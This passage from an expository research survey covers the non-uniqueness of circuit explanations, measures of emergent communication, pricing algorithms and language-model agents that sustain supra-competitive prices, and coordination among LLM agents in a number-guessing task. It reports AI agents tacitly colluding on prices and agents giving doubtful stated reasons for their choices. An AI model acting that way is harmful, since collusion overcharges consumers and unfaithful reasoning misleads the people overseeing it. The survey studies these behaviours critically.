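Researchers who tested only for faithfulness and minimality could publish either A or B as the circuit, depending on where they started. Testing for completeness as well corrects this, but a circuit with 26 components has about 67 million possible sets of components to remove, so researchers can test only a sample.

Passing these tests does not establish what a circuit computes. Researchers can test an explanation further by checking whether it predicts the network's behaviour on inputs, or under interventions, that they did not use to find it. In one such test, the Sokoban agent succeeded on a much larger board after researchers changed its kernels.

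Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether only one explanation can meet the field's usual criteria. They trained networks on logical functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough that the researchers could test every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first that worked.

Researchers tried two strategies for explaining a trained network's behaviour. The first was to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. Many different circuits reproduced it, and each had more than one possible interpretation. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for activity in the network that matches its steps. For example, a network can compute XOR by checking for "at least one but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Several algorithms matched the same network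 under the usual tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

These networks are an extreme case because their behaviour on XOR's four possible inputs rules out few candidate explanations. A larger task provides more ways to rule out an explanation, but a larger network also contains vastly more candidates, too many for anyone to list. Researchers who find one good circuit in a language model usually do not know how many others would have passed the same tests.

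Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. On a pragmatic view like that of Williams and colleagues, a network can have several good explanations, as long as each lets researchers predict and control it. The opposing view is that contradictory explanations cannot all describe what the network does, so if they all pass the tests, the tests are too weak.

How much it matters to have more than one explanation depends on how they differ. In the network with duplicate components, A and B are each part of the correct explanation, and someone who knows about only one of them will go wrong only when trying to disable the behaviour. Two algorithms with different intermediate steps are a more serious problem, because they can lead to different predictions about what happens when someone changes one of those steps. Researchers could make that change to decide between them. This test matters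 most when they want to claim that a model did not consider something, such as whether it was being tested, because they need to rule out explanations in which it did.

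## Explaining coordination in groups of learned agents

Trained agents, like any others, may coordinate because they respond to a shared cue, because one follows another, or because they adjust to each other. Agents that learned together, or that run on the same language model, may also coordinate because of what each of them learned, even if none of them now responds to the others. Researchers have faced the problem of telling these causes apart in agents that invent their own signals, in algorithms that set prices, and in groups of language models.

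### Messages that nobody uses

Researchers who study emergent communication give learned agents a channel with no built-in code and see whether the agents invent a code. The researchers often check whether an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that such a relation can arise even when the other agents ignore the messages.

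Their two agents play a game in rounds. Each round has a new pair of payoff tables, which give each agent's reward for every combination of actions, and both agents see both tables. One agent sends a message, the other sees it and replies, and then both act at once. After training, one agent clearly signalled what it was about to do. Lowe and colleagues measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. They then repeated the training with three changes:

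| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receiver gets a random message instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

When the receiver got random messages instead of the sender's, the sender's messages could not affect anyone, but they still predicted the sender's own actions as well as before. This happened because its messages and actions came from two outputs of the same hidden layers. Training arranged those layers so that situations calling for different actions produced different activity, and the messages therefore differed too, even when the message output had random weights. When messages and actions came from separate networks, the relation between them almost disappeared.

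Lowe and colleagues therefore distinguish two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions. Positive listening means that at least one message would make the receiver behave differently from how it behaves with no message. To measure listening, they hold a game fixed, set the message to each possible value in turn and work out how the receiver's choice changes:

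$$CIC = \sum_m p(m)\sum_a p(a|do(m))\,\log\frac{p(a|do(m))}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(m)$ is the probability that the sender sends message $m$, $p(a|do(m))$ is the probability that the receiver chooses action $a$ when the experimenter supplies $m$, and $p(a)$ is the average of $p(a|do(m))$ over the messages. The causal influence of communication applies Ay and Polani's information flow to one game at a time. Changing the message made almost no difference to the receiver in 89.3 per cent of the games with two actions and 99.9 per cent of those with eight.

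We should calculate this separately for each game. Suppose a sender always announces its action truthfully and the receiver always makes the best reply. In some games the best reply to "left" is left, and in others it is right. If we pool the games, each message goes with each reply half the time and the mutual information is zero, although the receiver acts on every message. An earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, has this flaw.

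Lowe and colleagues trained probes to predict the other agent's action. Leaving out the message hardly reduced the probes' accuracy, because the payoff tables already contained the relevant information, so the receivers had little reason to use the messages. Lowe and colleagues also warn against testing for communication by switching off the channel after training, which has the same weakness as setting a component's activity to zero.

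*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, adopts the distinction and explains when it is needed. If one agent has to tell another which object to pick, success itself shows that they communicate. In richer environments, agents may succeed without communicating. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) notes that positive listening is still a weak requirement, since an agent meets it by reacting to a single message, and adds a version that accounts for how sensitively the agent listens.

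The two requirements also reflect different ideas of what a signal is. In *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023) contrast the view that signals transmit information with the view that they influence what others do. Speaker consistency can be high for a signal that only transmits information, whereas causal influence requires the signal to affect someone. They also counted words in two classic books on signalling. In David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), "information" appears 11 times and "coordination" 138 times. In Brian Skyrms's *Signals* (2010), "information" appears 358 times and "coordination" 7 times.

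### The forced price cut

Pricing algorithms can coordinate without sending each other messages. Two competing firms both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain in the short run by undercutting the other. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, had two learning algorithms face this choice in a simulated market. Every period, each algorithm chooses one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 for a product that costs 1 to make. The competitive price is 1.473. When both firms charge it, each earns 0.223 per period, and neither could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.925, and each firm would earn 0.337.

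The algorithms use Q-learning. Each keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the long-run profit it expects from charging price $a$ if $s$ was the pair of prices in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs and 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period the algorithm updates one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the algorithm has just earned, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\delta = 0.95$ is the weight on future profit, and $\alpha = 0.15$ sets how far one result shifts the estimate. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random. In the main experiment, it picks at random about one time in seven after 500,000 periods and one in 3,000 after two million.

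Over 1,000 sessions, the algorithms earned 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, which gave each a total profit of about 0.32. To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period, then let both follow their learned strategies.

Suppose two algorithms both charge 1.78, which earns each of them 0.323 per period. If the first algorithm makes the most profitable cut, to about 1.6, it earns 0.355 for one period. In the next period, the second algorithm cuts its own price by about 13 per cent to 1.54, and the first charges about the same. Both earn only about 0.25, so the first algorithm has already lost more than twice what it gained. In most sessions, prices were back to normal after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first algorithm's long-run profit in more than 95 per cent of cases, usually by 3 to 4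 per cent.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, and three other results supported this. When they reduced $\delta$ to 0.35, so that future punishment would matter much less, the extra profit fell to 16 per cent of the maximum. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, made only modest gains. After a small forced cut, both algorithms cut their prices further, which the researchers thought would be hard to explain if the system were simply returning to its resting point.

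### Whether retaliation keeps prices high

The main rival explanation is that the algorithms never learn that undercutting would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attributed apparent collusion to imperfect exploration. It also gives conditions under which prices stay above the competitive level for any number of firms, because the algorithms lock in a set of prices once experimentation ends. It classes this lock-in as spurious collusion, a term that Calvano and colleagues introduced in 2023 for high prices that persist because the algorithms fail to find a profitable price cut. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites an analysis in which Q-learning algorithms that explored enough did not collude.

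Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the punishment explanation on 1,024 trained pairs of algorithms with learning switched off. They first reproduced the original result. After one algorithm was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and both returned to their earlier prices or price cycle in 1,006 pairs.

They then forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level. The other again cut its price, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, in 960 pairs. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction to price rises. A rule that punishes any departure from the usual prices would also produce this cut, so the result does not rule out punishment, but it makes the reaction look less like a response to cheating.

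The return to high prices is even weaker evidence. With learning off, the last two prices determine the next two, so Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could follow the path from all 225 starting points. In each of 914 pairs, every path led to the same price or cycle of prices. Such a pair will recover from any disturbance. Even pairs with randomly filled tables recovered in 70.4 per cent of trials, though they took almost three times as long as trained pairs, which recovered in 99.2 per cent. Calvano and colleagues had also found that most of their pairs recovered from every starting point, and had read this as cooperation resuming after punishment. Recovery is expected under both interpretations, so it cannot show which is right.

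A calculation of what each algorithm could have earned is more informative. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But an algorithm that knew exactly how its partner would react, and could plan a whole series of prices, would have earned 17.5 per cent more on average. The retaliation therefore deters a brief cut but not a well-planned series of prices. Calvano and colleagues had found an average possible gain of only 0.2 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that figure was so low because the earlier calculation considered only a single change from the usual prices. Differences in training may also explain part of the gap, since the gain was 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until their strategies stabilised, as in the original study.

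Retaliation can affect prices only during training, when random choices produce price cuts. If someone rewrote one trained algorithm's table so that it ignored price cuts but responded to the usual prices as before, both algorithms would go on charging the same prices, because neither would ever make a cut. The best test would be to prevent retaliation while the algorithms learn and see whether prices still rise. Calvano and colleagues' memoryless algorithms come close to this, and the modest gains those algorithms made support the punishment explanation. However, removing memory also removes everything else an algorithm could do with past prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which even simpler algorithms, which could not punish, reached high prices.

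When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from different training runs, prices fell from 67 to 13 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This happened even when both algorithms came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Each had learned to work with one partner, much as some evolved agents on the ring worked well only with a copy of themselves. Coordination also weakened when the algorithms had more prices to choose from. With 200 prices instead of 15, and the same amount of training, the figure fell from 64 to 23 per cent. The table then has eight million entries, so the algorithms can explore only a small part of it. Less exploration therefore does not always mean higher prices. The algorithms seem to need enough experience together to learn to coordinate, but not so much that they discover how to exploit each other.

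### Language models that set prices

Q-learning is an unlikely tool for a real firm because it needs hundreds of thousands of periods to learn and, according to critics such as den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, competitors could exploit it. Language models avoid the long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested them in the same kind of market. Each model had instructions to maximise one firm's long-run profit, along with data on past prices and that firm's own sales. It had no information on how demand worked or whether its rival was a computer, and it could communicate only through prices.

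Pairs of models quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Repeating that the model should focus on long-run profit led to higher prices than mentioning that a lower price could increase sales, though neither version suggested colluding. In an August 2026 version of the study, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold with the newer GPT-5.2.

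The models may be responding to each other, or each may have learned from its training text that price wars are bad for business. A regression analysis supports the first explanation, since a model tended to charge less for several periods after its rival did. But these were ordinary sessions, in which each model's prices could affect the other's, so forcing a change in one model's price would be a cleaner test. Fish and colleagues found similar results when the two firms used different pricing agents, so coordination doesn't require identical models. However, different language models learn from much of the same text, so they could share a tendency to avoid price wars.

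A shared dislike of price wars less naturally explains coordination in which the agents do different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that sold several goods divided the market between them. We would expect two identical models with the same tendency to favour the same goods, so something must have made them diverge. The models may have responded to each other's sales, but differences in the firms' costs could also lead them to specialise.

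### Why the mechanism matters to competition law

Consumers pay too much whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what the law can do. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition policy usually targets explicit agreements, so algorithms that collude without communicating would escape it. They follow economists in using "collusion" only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments, so high prices alone don't prove collusion.

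If each algorithm contains a rule for punishing rivals, a regulator could test for it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue from their results against treating these pairs as if they had an agreement. They suggest disrupting the pairing instead, for example through new competitors or retraining. The disruption would probably work only for a while. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms from different sessions and let them keep learning, the extra profit dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, but the algorithms partly restored it over tens of thousands of periods.

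Language models pose a different problem, because banning instructions to collude would not catch the harmless-looking wording that raised prices in experiments by Fish and colleagues. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, an official at the US Department of Justice, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He argued that a company cannot claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works.

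### Groups that guess a number

Agents that run on the same language model may simply behave alike. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied a task in which behaving alike leads to failure. Each of ten agents guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know the size of the group or see one another's guesses. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

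If the target is 83 and all ten agents guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If they all move up to 9, the total is 90, which is too high. Agents that always act alike will go back and forth for ever. To succeed, three must guess 9 while the other seven guess 8.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the second, each agent also received a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents received personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions.

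Riedl tested whether the groups were more than collections of similar agents by looking for synergy in how two agents' current guesses predict their next ones. But the task can produce synergy even if no agent takes account of another. Suppose two agents each guess high or low at random, and the total is too high only if both guess high. Each guess alone gives 0.31 bits about the feedback, and the two together give 0.81, so at least 0.19 bits are synergistic. If both agents follow only the feedback, that synergy will appear in their next guesses.

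Riedl therefore compared the data with several controls. Shuffling guesses among the agents within a round removes stable roles, while shifting their guesses in time disrupts their alignment with one another. Another control used simulated agents that only search by halving the range. The results depended heavily on the control:

| Test for synergy between pairs | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
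|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with a significant result (guesses in two bins) | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| p-value after removing time trends (three bins) | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| p-value against simulated searchers (three bins) | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Only the groups told to think about others showed more synergy than the simulated searchers would produce. This comparison is the most relevant control because it accounts for the effect of the shared feedback. But the same groups failed the test that removed time trends, a failure Riedl attributes to sparse data. One p-value of 0.025 among so many tests is modest evidence.

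A second measure compares how well the group's error $V$ predicts its own next value with how well the individual guesses $X_k$ predict it:

$$I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

A positive value means that the total predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added. The result was highly significant for all the groups combined, but only 3.5 per cent of groups had significant results individually, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. This suggests at most a slight tendency across many groups.

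Riedl's clearest finding concerns groups of three agents, whose guesses predicted the group's next error only in the third condition. However, the three together predicted it no better than the best pair among them. Riedl concludes that the agents were mostly aligning with the common feedback. That feedback resembles a shared cue, except that the agents' own guesses produce it.

The effect of the prompt varied by model. Groups of the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 14 per cent of the time with personas alone but only 5.5 per cent with the instruction to think about others. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 59 and 61 per cent. Each group consisted of copies of one model, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of common training from those of mutual adjustment. Researchers could separate them by mixing models within a group, or by giving one group the feedback from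 another group with the same target. If agents given another group's feedback still settled into complementary roles, those roles could not depend on feedback about their own guesses.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that a group's behaviour is emergent only if its members carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They acknowledge that the result depends on how researchers choose the parts, target, time scale and measure of redundancy. They also distinguish detecting synergy from identifying its cause.

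Riedl and Rosas give another example, in which the alternative to synergy is that people copied an AI. In a study by Riedl and Ben Weidmann, people answered questions alone and then with an AI system. They improved even on questions that the AI could not answer by itself, so they were not just copying its answers. Riedl and Rosas see this as evidence of synergy. But an AI that gets the final answer wrong may still supply a useful fact, so the AI could have helped the people without being helped by them.

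### Reading what the agents write

Language-model agents also write out their reasoning. In Riedl's third condition, one agent wrote that if others guessed 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely", as if it were choosing a complementary role. However, its instructions had told it to consider the others' roles, so it might have written this whatever determined its guess. The explanation needs a separate test, as with the model that misdescribed how it added numbers.

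Some of the agents' stated reasons look doubtful. Agents often justified starting near the middle by citing their persona's experience, such as herding cattle. But the instructions already told every agent to start there, and Riedl found no evidence that a group's success depended on which personas it contained.

In other cases, the written reasoning helped to identify a problem. Agents based on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes deliberated endlessly. Their text showed that they had noticed 8 was too low and 9 too high, and some realised that the others might be changing their guesses, but they could not decide how to respond. Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess after reconsidering more than once, and the agents became more reliable. This remedy would not have been apparent from the guesses alone.

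Fish and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's stated reasoning affects its prices. Models whose instructions led to higher prices also wrote more about avoiding price wars, but the instructions could have caused both. The researchers therefore reset a session to an earlier point, replaced the model's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars, and let the model continue. The model then charged substantially more. When the inserted passage was about undercutting the rival or exploring new prices, it charged less.

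This shows that the text can influence the price. The written reasons may still be incomplete, because a factor they omit could also affect the price. The result also does not explain why models write about price wars. Fish and colleagues leave open what in the training causes this, since nobody can yet reliably trace such a tendency to particular training documents.
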